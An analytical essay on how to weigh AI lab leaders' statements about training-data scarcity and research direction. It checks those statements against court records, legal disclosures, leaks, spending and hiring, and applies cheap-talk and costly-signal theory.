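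In the GPT-4.5 team's April 2025 video, a speaker said that OpenAI had mostly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 onward it was "much more data bound" "for some aspects of the data". People who cite the remark tend to leave out the words "for some aspects". Neither Lockwood nor Deciphr AI's notes identify the speaker, and the notes also shorten the name of Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, to "Amin Chian". A careful record would get the speaker's name from the video, because Altman also took part, and a remark by the researcher who ran the training is better evidence about data than one by the chief executive.

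"Data bound" probably means that useful data was growing more slowly than compute, as in the earlier example of a developer with 15 trillion tokens whose extra compute brought smaller and smaller gains. It does not mean that OpenAI had run out of data, since the company had just scaled up its data for GPT-4.5.

The same video contains much more optimistic remarks. A speaker said that it would be "a little foolish" to predict walls without a reason, because researchers were starting to combine improvements in data efficiency of "10% here, 20% there". That gives outsiders something to calculate with. If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, offsetting one year of growth takes about

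$$\frac{\ln 2.4}{\ln 1.1}\approx 9$$

improvements of 10%, or five of 20%. That might be achievable for a company that puts many of its researchers on the problem, but it would have to find as many again every year. OpenAI hasn't published how many it has found, so the forecast remains open.

OpenAI's next steps are consistent with the team's account but don't prove it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and attributes this mainly to better post-training. In its illustration, OpenAI could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. A company with unlimited text might well have made the same choice, because in that example it is about nine times cheaper.

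**Google.** Within about a month, three of Google's technical leaders made statements that seem to conflict. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Vinyals wrote on X that the improvement in pretraining was as large as any his team had seen, and that he saw no walls ahead. In December, Borgeaud described the move into a data-limited regime. That month, someone at NeurIPS asked Dean whether pretraining data was running out. According to notes by an attendee, gdymind, Dean replied "I don't quite buy it" and explained that Gemini had trained on only some of the available video.

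All three can be right, because Vinyals was talking about how much pretraining had improved, Borgeaud about data growing more slowly than compute, and Dean about the total supply of data, including video. Vinyals and Borgeaud both worked on the Chinchilla paper, so they would know that a model can improve a great deal even when a shortage of text limits how much extra compute helps. Vinyals' post also doesn't contradict his earlier remark that each improvement takes exponentially more effort, since Google may have put in much more effort.

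Dean's explanation of Gemini 3's gains also makes the statements easier to reconcile. According to gdymind's notes, he credited many small ideas, each worth perhaps 3%, 5% or 8%. Twenty 5% improvements would compound to about a 2.7-fold gain, even if the dataset didn't grow. But these are one listener's notes from a question session, so the numbers may be off-the-cuff examples.

Sutskever's remark that Gemini seemed to have got more out of pretraining may not be independent of Vinyals' post on Twitter (now X). It came a week later, and Sutskever gave Twitter as his source. Recording the two as separate confirmations could count one statement twice, and that statement came from a Gemini leader at the launch of his own product.

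### Plans and forecasts that can now be scored

Statements about research direction are often easier to check than statements about data, because products eventually appear or fail to appear.

In April 2023, Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of ever-larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, but he said parameter counts might still rise.

This forecast looked good for almost two years. Every model OpenAI released in that time was smaller than GPT-4, according to tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes, so outsiders infer them from prices and speed. Then in February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Altman called "a giant, expensive model". Fortune put its price at 15 to 30 times that of GPT-4o.

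Altman's forecast started to look better again after GPT-4.5 launched. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop offering the model to developers, and GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. His forecast was wrong if it meant that companies would stop building giant models, but fairly good if it meant that size would no longer be the main source of improvement. Epoch AI expects GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though, so a judgment made in 2025 might not hold.

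In the April 2025 video, a member of the GPT-4.5 team recalled that the project had started "basically two years ago or so", or around April 2023, because a big new computing cluster was on its way. So OpenAI may have been planning its largest model at about the time its chief executive told an audience that the era of giant models was ending. He may not have considered a tenfold increase in compute "giant", or the plans may have come a few months later. But an outsider who took his remark as a report of OpenAI's plans would have been badly misled.

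In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over four years.

People usually shorten this to "20% of its compute", which is a different promise. OpenAI had committed a fixed amount, measured in 2023. If its computing power quadrupled in a year, the same amount would be 5% of the new total.

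OpenAI seems to have broken even the smaller promise. In May 2024, people familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that month that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then broke up the team, less than a year into the planned four. It has never published how much compute the team used, so outsiders can't calculate the exact shortfall. Checking the promise would require knowing how much compute OpenAI had in July 2023 and how much it gave the team each year.

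**Merging reasoning into GPT-5.** In a post in February 2025, Altman laid out OpenAI's next releases, and these plans were specific enough to score one by one:

| Plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Release GPT-4.5 within weeks | Done, about two weeks later |
| Make it the last model without a chain of thought | Broken in April 2025 with GPT-4.1 |
| Combine the GPT models and the reasoning models in GPT-5, within months | Done in August 2025 |
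| Include o3, a reasoning model, in GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately | Broken in April 2025, when o3 came out on its own |

OpenAI met the main goal. Altman had promised a system that would integrate OpenAI's technology, and GPT-5 did this with a fast model, a reasoning model, and software that chose between them, though one could argue that this wasn't really a merger. The parts of his promise that OpenAI broke concerned the order and packaging of products, which matter much less for working out where research was heading.

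A critic quoted in Fortune (2025) two days after Altman's post did worse on the same subject. The critic argued that scaling data and compute "didn't even get us to GPT-5", which remained "elusive" even with models that reason for longer. OpenAI released GPT-5 six months later. The critic could reply that GPT-5 was not the hundredfold step in pretraining that the name had once implied. On that reading, the complaint was about pretraining, and the release of a product called GPT-5 neither confirms nor refutes it.

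Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a page about a talk by Dean, summarises his view that only a handful of well-resourced companies will have the largest and most capable models. This seems likely, but nobody can score the forecast until whoever records it puts a number on "handful" and decides whether a company six months behind still counts as having one of the most capable models.

In about March 2026, Altman bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would be as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models, and LSTMs are the type they replaced. In the words Marcus quotes, Altman says only that a better architecture probably exists, and he could still believe that the current one is enough for AGI. But in his headline, Marcus presents the statement as Altman conceding that AGI needs breakthroughs beyond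 scaling.

Marcus groups Altman's bet with Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and Mark Zuckerberg's delay of a Meta model, and concludes that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling. This inference is weak because a company can be badly organised, or hold back a model, for reasons unrelated to whether scaling works.

His own forecast has no deadline, the same defect as Sutskever's undated ones. He writes that scaling would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". Without a deadline, every year before AGI seems to confirm this, and once somebody builds AGI, people could still argue about whether scaling was responsible. Altman's bet has no date either. A reader could test these claims by setting a deadline, such as the end of 2030, but should record that it wasn't part of the original claims.

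### Do technical staff make more checkable statements?

In this sample, researchers are more precise than chief executives. Borgeaud and the GPT-4.5 team named data as a specific limit on their work, while Altman posted only "there is no wall". But even precise statements can be hard to check. OpenAI keeps private the figures that would show whether it was short of data in 2025. The table has five statements about data from people in technical posts at OpenAI or Google, and only Sutskever's from 2023 can be clearly judged from public evidence.

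The chief executives' statements were, if anything, easier to score. Musk and Altman made claims about the whole field, and public datasets were enough to show that two of these claims were wrong. Altman's statements about his product plans were the easiest to check. They were mostly right, which makes sense because a chief executive decides what the company releases but not how much text exists.

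It may help to sort lab leaders' statements by subject first, then by speaker. A chief executive is a good source on next quarter's releases, while a head of pretraining is a better source on whether the last training run was short of text. Neither has much special knowledge of what AI will look like in ten years.

Most of the apparent contradictions also shrink when each statement is compared with the claim it concerns. An exception is that Musk thought AI companies had used up human data in 2024, while Dean doubted a year later that it was running out. Both can be right only if Musk meant text alone, and even then the growth of DeepSeek's and Microsoft's datasets is evidence against his claim.

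These patterns come from about fifteen statements, far too few to show how reliable any group is. The table is also more likely to include dramatic remarks, which journalists and bloggers repeat, than dull but accurate answers from technical interviews. Most of the entries come from current or former OpenAI leaders, only one from xAI, and none from Anthropic, so the record can't support a ranking of companies.

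A fairer sample would select statements by a rule instead of starting from famous quotations. For example, someone could choose the chief executive and the head of pretraining at each of five companies, go through every public interview they gave in one year, and record every statement about data, however unremarkable. Two people could then score the statements separately without seeing the speakers' names. This would take a few weeks, and the sample would have to include Altman's and Musk's less notable interviews as well as their posts on X.

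## Checking statements against other evidence of what labs do

Published token counts settled only a few of the lab leaders' claims about data. Companies also buy data, hire people, build data centres, defend lawsuits and file documents with regulators, and their staff talk to reporters. Outsiders can check a statement against evidence of any of these activities, but they need to know what that evidence can show and how long it takes to become public.

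### Court records

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. Court records are therefore outsiders' best evidence of what people in a company told each other when they didn't expect anyone else to read it.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the company for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. According to his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), co-founder Ben Mann downloaded 196,640 pirated books in January or February 2021, within weeks of Anthropic's founding. The company added at least 5 million pirated copies that June and 2 million more in July 2022.

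Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, but it grew wary of training on pirated copies "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on print books, many of them second-hand, and its contractors cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

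Anthropic does not appear to have collected books because it was running out of text. It began collecting them in 2021, when training runs used only a small part of the web. The books it bought in 2024 gave it a legal alternative to its pirated copies, so the purchases don't show that it needed more text than before. Its engineers also compared different selections of books and trained on only some of them, which a company desperate for text would not do.

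The books also contained fairly little text. Alsup listed 22 pirated copies of six of the authors' works, or 3.7 copies of each. If that was typical, the 7.2 million copies were about 2 million different books, and at 140,000 tokens per book they held

$$\frac{7.2\times10^{6}}{3.7}\times 140{,}000 \approx 2.7\times10^{11}\ \text{tokens}$$

That is 270 billion tokens, less than 2% of what Meta used for Llama 3. (Less popular books probably had fewer duplicates, but even if there were no duplicates at all, the total would be only about a trillion tokens.) Anthropic wanted the books for their quality, and Alsup wrote that the company valued accurate facts, clear analysis and "good writing". He also wrote that it could have managed without books by spending more on staff writers, engineers and computing. The case is good evidence that well-written text was worth a lot to Anthropic, but little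 evidence of how soon text will run out.

Lawyers collect only what matters to the lawsuit, and companies fight to keep the rest private. The most useful document for the data question would have been a spreadsheet showing the contents of the training data for various Anthropic models. Anthropic handed it over and then took it back in April 2025, and the two sides were still arguing about it when Alsup ruled. Because Anthropic had asked him to decide without a trial, he also had to read disputed facts in the authors' favour. He assumed, for instance, that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. The internal messages he quotes are therefore better evidence than his own descriptions.

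Alsup's order came 16 months after Turvey joined Anthropic and more than four years after the first download, so it doesn't show what the company trains on now.

Two days after that order, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, Kadrey v. Meta. Meta had copied books from "shadow libraries" of pirated works without getting licences, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025). The plaintiffs said Meta had used its initial download, in October 2022, only to see whether the books made good training data. Chhabria called this a reasonable first step towards training a model, in a passage quoted in the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025).

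Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge*. Talks stalled in spring 2023, and Mark Zuckerberg approved using unlicensed material instead. Discussing that budget shows that Meta took books seriously, but it is weaker evidence than a payment. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic later agreed to pay in a settlement doesn't measure what the books were worth to it, because Anthropic didn't know about that cost when it downloaded them.

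### What the law makes companies publish

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists 12 required items, including the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed any data, and whether it used synthetic data. The law sets no specific penalty, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

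Companies have disclosed very little under California's training data law. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few short paragraphs long. OpenAI states that it uses synthetic data and "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video, but names no datasets. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. Inflection AI, a smaller company, was a bit more specific in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). The company commissioned some datasets and generated others from "synthetic distilled data", according to the statement, which suggests that it trained partly on another model's output.

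Anthropic's California disclosure puts the amount of text, images and other media at "billions of tokens". In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the critic Tyler Johnston says this is too low by four to six orders of magnitude. He is right that it is far too low, but six orders of magnitude above a billion is a quadrillion tokens, more than three times the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated was usable. Johnston also points out that Anthropic left out its scanned books.

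The European Union's AI Act requires companies to fill in a standard template for each general-purpose model they release, and this form produced better answers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion text tokens and includes "acquired physical texts" among the sources. Size and sources were the two things Johnston had criticised, so a vague answer on one form may only mean that nobody asked a precise question.

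The template also includes a question about which models wrote a company's synthetic data. The table gives the answers from Anthropic's summary, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Released in the EU | Date on summary | Models that made the synthetic data |
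|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2 July 2026 | Gemini 3 models, and possibly internal ones |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | GPT-5, the o-series and GPT-4 models, plus unnamed internal and outside models |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Only the types of model, some of them unreleased Anthropic models |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed internal and outside models |

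(Google's summary covers later members of the Gemini 3 family too, which may be why it lists Gemini 3 models as a source for Gemini 3.)

In May 2023, Sam Altman predicted that all training data would soon be synthetic. These answers show that the prediction has been wrong for his own company as well, since OpenAI's list for Astra still includes Common Crawl, pages from its own web crawler, data from partners, and work by "experienced professionals". OpenAI says it uses synthetic data for subjects, languages and tasks where specialised data is "comparatively scarce". This is better evidence of a shortage of particular kinds of data than of a general shortage of text.

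None of the four summaries gives the synthetic share, so readers can't tell whether it was 5% or 70%. The size bands don't help much either. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, which Meta had already passed in 2024, and a company that used the entire 300 trillion would report the same band. All four models are in that band. Kieran Maynard, who collects the summaries in a database, reports in *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* that Meta's Muse Spark is too. Maynard makes the same complaint about the bands in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*.

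OpenAI's two summaries give the period of web collection as about 2018 to August 2025 for GPT-5.2 and about March 2013 to May 2026 for Astra. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else must have collected the oldest pages. Astra's period may start earlier because OpenAI looked for older text, or whoever filled in the form may have counted the period differently.

Video also moved from the middle band to the top one, which starts at a million hours. A million hours of non-stop speech would produce only 7 to 11 billion tokens of transcript, so the change is almost no evidence about whether OpenAI is replacing scarce text with video, as Jeff Dean suggested Google could.

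Some of the vagueness comes from the template, which calls for different amounts of detail about different sources to protect trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But companies also leave out details that the template does call for. It calls for a summary of the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. For Astra, OpenAI listed only types of site, such as "region-specific portals".

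The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has graded the summaries. In August 2026, its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no company had named the specific sites it crawled. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page later listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. DeepSeek-V4's summary gets a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. Its transparency grade is lower than Astra's, although DeepSeek published exact token counts in its technical report and OpenAI didn't. A poor grade on a summary is therefore not a reliable sign that a company is secretive about everything else.

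The summaries can come out long after a model's release. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-5.2 seven and a half months after the model came out and three days before EU enforcement began. Astra's was ready a day early, so future delays may be shorter. According to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. Those models include GPT-4.5, whose team described being short of data.

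A company that sells shares to the public has to list the risks to its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it hides a serious one. A prospectus also gives firmer numbers on data-licensing deals than press reports do. Reddit, which sells its users' posts for AI training, reported in its 2024 prospectus that its data-licensing contracts were worth $203 million in total over two to three years. It also told investors that the US Federal Trade Commission was looking into those sales.

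In the risk section of a prospectus, lawyers list almost anything that could go wrong, so "we may not be able to obtain enough training data" would mean little by itself in an AI company's prospectus. A specific loss, such as a named data source that the company can no longer use, would be stronger evidence, as would a change to the risk section from one year to the next.

### Leaks about training runs

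Leaks are often the earliest evidence. On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some staff thought it was not reliably better at coding, and the article gave a shortage of good training data as one cause. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Orion, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus and the next version of Google's Gemini were all falling short of what the companies had hoped for.

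The report about Orion held up well. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI reported that it scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 31% for the much cheaper GPT-4o and 61% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. In April 2025, OpenAI's team said data had limited some of the work. The leak came about three and a half months before the release and five months before the first on-the-record confirmation.

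The Google report was a poor guide to what came next. In March 2025, within five months of the leak, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went straight to the top of a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. The report could still have been accurate, since one version can disappoint and the next succeed, but it didn't mean that Google had stopped making progress.

The leaks about Anthropic conflicted. The company never released Claude 3.5 Opus. In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that the model had turned out well and that Anthropic had used it to generate training data for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this in January 2025, writing that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Sonnet. Outsiders could be sure only that Opus hadn't come out. The two explanations were incompatible and came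 from unnamed people, and the denial came from an executive with an interest in the answer.

The earlier reports on "Q*" (pronounced "Q star") were right about the direction of OpenAI's research, but the reported warning to its board is doubtful. In November 2023, days after the board had fired Altman and he had returned, Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a powerful discovery, a system that could solve some school-level maths problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon reported that a person familiar with the matter said the board had never received one. The Information reported that the work helped OpenAI get around the shortage of high-quality data by training on computer-generated data.

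Ten months later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which was far better at maths than its predecessors. That fits the leak. A reader in 2023 who ignored the talk of danger and noted the mentions of maths, reasoning and machine-generated data would have had a good idea of where OpenAI was heading. However, the link between Q* and o1 also rests partly on unnamed sources. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Q* had become a project called "Strawberry", and other reports connected Strawberry to o1.

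Leaks are more reliable about whether a project exists and roughly what it does than about why it turned out as it did, because most employees see only part of a training run. A leak that a model performed "below expectations" is especially hard to interpret when nobody outside the company knows what it expected. The model could fall short of a very ambitious forecast and still be a big improvement.

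### Money and hiring

A data purchase is better evidence than a remark on a podcast because the company has to spend money. But a payment often buys several things. OpenAI writes in its Astra summary that its partnerships may include the right to show a partner's articles to users, as well as access to archives that aren't public, and that it doesn't make such deals solely to get public data. The price of a newspaper licence is therefore a poor measure of what the text is worth for training, and part of it may be paid to avoid a lawsuit.

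Contracts for expert-made tasks are easier to interpret because the tasks have fewer uses besides training. The professionals who created "real-world knowledge work" for Astra were making only training data. Such contracts suggest that a company wants more from post-training. Industry-wide totals, such as Will Depue's figure of $7 billion a year, are still guesses.

Hiring can reveal a lab's plans early. Anyone who noticed in February 2024 that Anthropic had hired Turvey could have guessed that it wanted books, well over a year before Alsup's ruling. They would probably have been wrong to expect licences from publishers, which Turvey's background managing partnerships at Google suggested. He sent "an email or two" to major publishers, let the conversations lapse, and bought printed copies in bulk instead.

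Job advertisements are weaker evidence because a company can easily advertise a job and never fill it. A single opening for a "synthetic data researcher" shows only that someone wanted one. Twenty such openings on one team, at a company that had none a year earlier, would be stronger evidence, particularly if the new hires later publish on the subject.

### Why data centres don't show faith in pretraining

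Commentators often treat spending on data centres as proof that AI companies still believe in scaling up pretraining. The same chips can do several jobs, though, and it takes surprisingly little use by customers to match a pretraining run. Training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token, while running it takes about $2N$. If $D$ is the number of training tokens, the number of customer tokens that takes as much compute as the whole run is

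$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

whatever the size of the model. For a run on 30 trillion tokens, that is 90 trillion customer tokens. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, or about 43 trillion a day. At that rate, its users would get through 90 trillion tokens in about two days. (Much of that traffic goes to small models, so Google could not really repeat its largest training run every two days.)

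Reinforcement learning also takes compute without needing new web text, as do the experiments researchers run before committing to a large model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. The final training runs of released models took only a minority of the research spending. A company could therefore double its computing budget without increasing the size of its largest pretraining run.

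The clearest example is GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5 by Epoch AI's estimate. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centres over four years. Someone who took this as a bet on pretraining would have expected GPT-5 to use far more compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model, so this is an outside estimate. Launch prices support it. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $10 for GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5 is much smaller, although OpenAI could also have accepted a lower profit. The estimate is good evidence of what OpenAI chose to do in 2025, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was short of text, since post-training was probably the cheaper way to improve a model even if it had plenty.

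Announcements about data centres still help us judge what a company will be able to do. A company without enough chips can't do a hundredfold larger pretraining run, whatever its leaders believe. But we can't tell from the chips alone how the company will use them.

### System cards and later papers

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card or model card the same day, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. The descriptions of training data in these cards tend to be short and similar. OpenAI and Google described the data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 only very briefly, according to the think tank Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In its California disclosure, Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for the period in which it collected data, but Johnston couldn't find that period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7.

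Readers can't learn much about a company's research direction from its list of data sources, because most companies use the same ones. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's sources as crawling, its own products, licences, human annotation and synthetic data, and OpenAI could give nearly the same list. A company reveals more about its plans when it explains what it left out. For example, Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

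A lab's silence about its data proves very little. Anthropic's California disclosure would have led readers to conclude that the company didn't use scanned books, but Alsup's order shows that it had bought millions. In its March 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it would give no details about the dataset, for reasons of competition and safety. After that, a missing token count in an OpenAI document could mean that the number was disappointing or impressive, or just that OpenAI doesn't publish such numbers. Silence is more informative when a company breaks a habit, as Meta did when it published no technical report for Llama 4 after detailed ones for earlier models. Even then, the reason may be ordinary, such as a rushed release or a lawsuit over training data.

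Later papers can fill some of the gaps. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and people soon suspected the company of copying the output of OpenAI's models. In September, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, in which DeepSeek added details missing from the original, partly because reviewers had asked questions. DeepSeek acknowledged that its pretraining text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose. It also put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, on top of the much larger cost of the pretrained model.

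A company chooses which papers to publish, and it is probably least likely to describe the methods that give it a big advantage. A paper is therefore good evidence that researchers tried a method, but weaker evidence that the company's best model depends on it. Papers from closed companies may also describe methods that those companies have already replaced.

### Which evidence to trust about research direction

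This is a reasonable ranking, from most to least useful, of evidence about what a company's researchers are actually working on. It puts reliability ahead of speed, so leaks would move to the top for someone who needs an answer before a model comes out.

| Evidence | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents in court | One to four years later | Covers only what the lawsuit is about |
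| Detailed papers by the company | At release or months later | The company chooses what to reveal |
| Leaks with separate sources | Often months before release | Unreliable about causes |
| Data purchases and hiring | Within weeks, if they become public | Often several possible purposes |
| Disclosures required by law | A day before release to eight months after | Too vague to show priorities |
| Spending on data centres | Often years ahead | The same chips serve every purpose |

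The ranking of evidence depends on the question. Legal disclosures rank near the bottom here, but they are among the best evidence on whether a company uses synthetic data at all, since a false answer could lead to a fine in Europe. For the size of a pretraining run, a technical report with a token count is better evidence than anything in a court file.

A claim deserves much more weight when different kinds of evidence support it than when one kind is repeated. OpenAI's trouble with Orion appeared in a leak, in the scores OpenAI published for GPT-4.5, and in its team's remarks about data. The people behind these sources had different reasons to speak, and at least the scores didn't depend on anyone's memory.

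News coverage can make one source look like many. Dozens of sites repeated The Information's Orion story in November 2024, but the articles that only cited The Information added no evidence. Bloomberg's article counts for more because Bloomberg did its own reporting, though its unnamed sources could have included some of the same people, or colleagues who had heard about the same disappointing test. Together, the two articles are stronger evidence than one report but probably weaker than two independent ones.

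The same applies to better documents. Goodwin, Publishers Weekly and ChatGPT Is Eating the World all drew on the same ruling by Chhabria when they wrote about Kadrey v. Meta. Readers can avoid counting a source twice by tracing each article to the person or document that supplied the fact, and recording that instead of the article. An article that cites only "people familiar with the matter" counts as a copy unless it has a detail that the earlier reports didn't have.

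## Deciding how far a statement should move an estimate

After tracing a statement to the person who made it, readers still have to decide how much to believe it. People who follow AI tend to take one of two views.

On one view, what lab leaders say deserves a lot of weight because they see results that nobody else does. A head of pretraining knows whether the last tenfold increase in compute produced a worthwhile improvement, while outsiders have to guess from prices and leaks. Some lab leaders also helped work out the scaling laws that outsiders rely on.

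On the other view, lab leaders' statements are weak evidence because they always have a commercial reason to sound optimistic. They raise billions of dollars, recruit researchers who could work for a rival, and compete for customers. A chief executive who needs investors to pay for data centres would say that scaling works whether or not it does.

A speaker's knowledge limits what listeners can learn from a statement, and the speaker's interests affect how much of that knowledge reaches them. An executive may know everything about a training run, but if he would call it a success whether or not it was one, listeners learn nothing when he does. So it helps to ask how much more likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false.

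### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, doesn't bind the speaker, and can't be verified. Most of what lab leaders say on podcasts and social media nearly fits this definition.

Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company deciding whether to put a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that didn't suit her ability, she has no reason to lie about it, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

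A head of pretraining who tells his own company's data buyers that the next training run is short of code has good reason to be truthful, because a lie would get him the wrong data. If he wanted a rival to give up on pretraining, he would tell the rival that data had run out whether or not it had.

Lab leaders and their listeners usually have partly aligned interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn in such cases. Suppose $\theta$ is how much more improvement a company can get from pretraining, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the chief executive knows $\theta$, and to everyone else all values look equally likely. Listeners want an estimate as close to $\theta$ as possible, but the executive wants their estimate to be $\theta + b$, a little too high.

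Listeners can't rely on a precise claim even if they know the executive's bias $b$, because if they subtracted $b$, the executive would expect this and add it twice. A vague claim can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel proved that the executive will reveal, at most, which of several ranges the true value $\theta$ falls in.

Wolitzky (2024) gives the solution for $b = 0.1$ in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides from an MIT game theory course. There are two ranges, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1, so in effect the executive can say only "pretraining is struggling" or "pretraining is going well". Listeners then take the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An executive with $\theta = 0.2$ would like them to believe 0.3. He tells the truth, "struggling", because exaggerating to "going well" would lead them to 0.65, which is much further from 0.3 than 0.15 is.

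The general rule for the boundaries between ranges is

$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

which makes each range $4b$ wider than the one below it. The table shows what follows for different values of $b$. The last column is the reduction in the listener's expected squared error.

| How much the speaker wants to exaggerate ($b$) | Ranges listeners can tell apart | Uncertainty removed |
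|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

A moderate conflict of interest leaves a lot of information in what people say, but a larger one removes it completely. An optimist's bad news is also more precise than their good news, because their higher estimates cover wider ranges.

Nobody can measure $b$ for a real executive, such as Sam Altman, so the table can't be applied directly. The model also assumes that the executive would suffer if people became too optimistic. That is plausible for someone who will be blamed when the next model disappoints, but less so for someone who only has to close a funding round this month.

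But people are more honest than the theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin cite bargaining experiments in which people did better than they could have if everyone had lied whenever it helped them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the standard models as two extremes. In one, speakers can withhold information but can't lie, and in the other they can lie freely. Statements in a share prospectus are closer to the first extreme, and statements on a podcast are closer to the second.

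Comparisons can be more credible than overall verdicts. In another example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller wants a buyer to take one of two products and gains equally from either sale, so she can credibly say which is better. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a lab leader who always wants to sound successful might be believable when he says that reinforcement learning now helps more than pretraining. But Wolitzky doubts that such comparisons stay honest if the speaker has even a slight preference between the options. A founder whose company specialises in reinforcement learning would have a strong preference for it.

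How far a statement should move an estimate also depends on its audience. A lab leader may want investors to think pretraining has a long way to go and rivals to think it isn't worth the money. A public statement reaches both groups, so the temptations to mislead them in opposite directions can partly cancel out. But someone who would answer a colleague honestly may say nothing useful when competitors can hear.

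### Signals that cost something

A statement deserves more weight if the speaker would lose something by being wrong. In a 2023 report for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner define costly signals as statements or actions whose sender suffers a political, reputational or financial loss if they back down or break a promise. They describe four kinds, which the political scientist Kai Quek had distinguished by when the sender incurs the loss and whether it depends on what the sender does next. The examples below apply these four kinds to data and research direction.

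| Signal | When the sender pays | Can they avoid or recover the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | They avoid it by keeping their word | A company promises its investors in writing to publish how many distinct tokens its next model trains on |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A company spends millions on buying and scanning print books, as Anthropic did |
| Installment costs | Later, usually in stages | No | A company signs a binding three-year contract for a website's archive |
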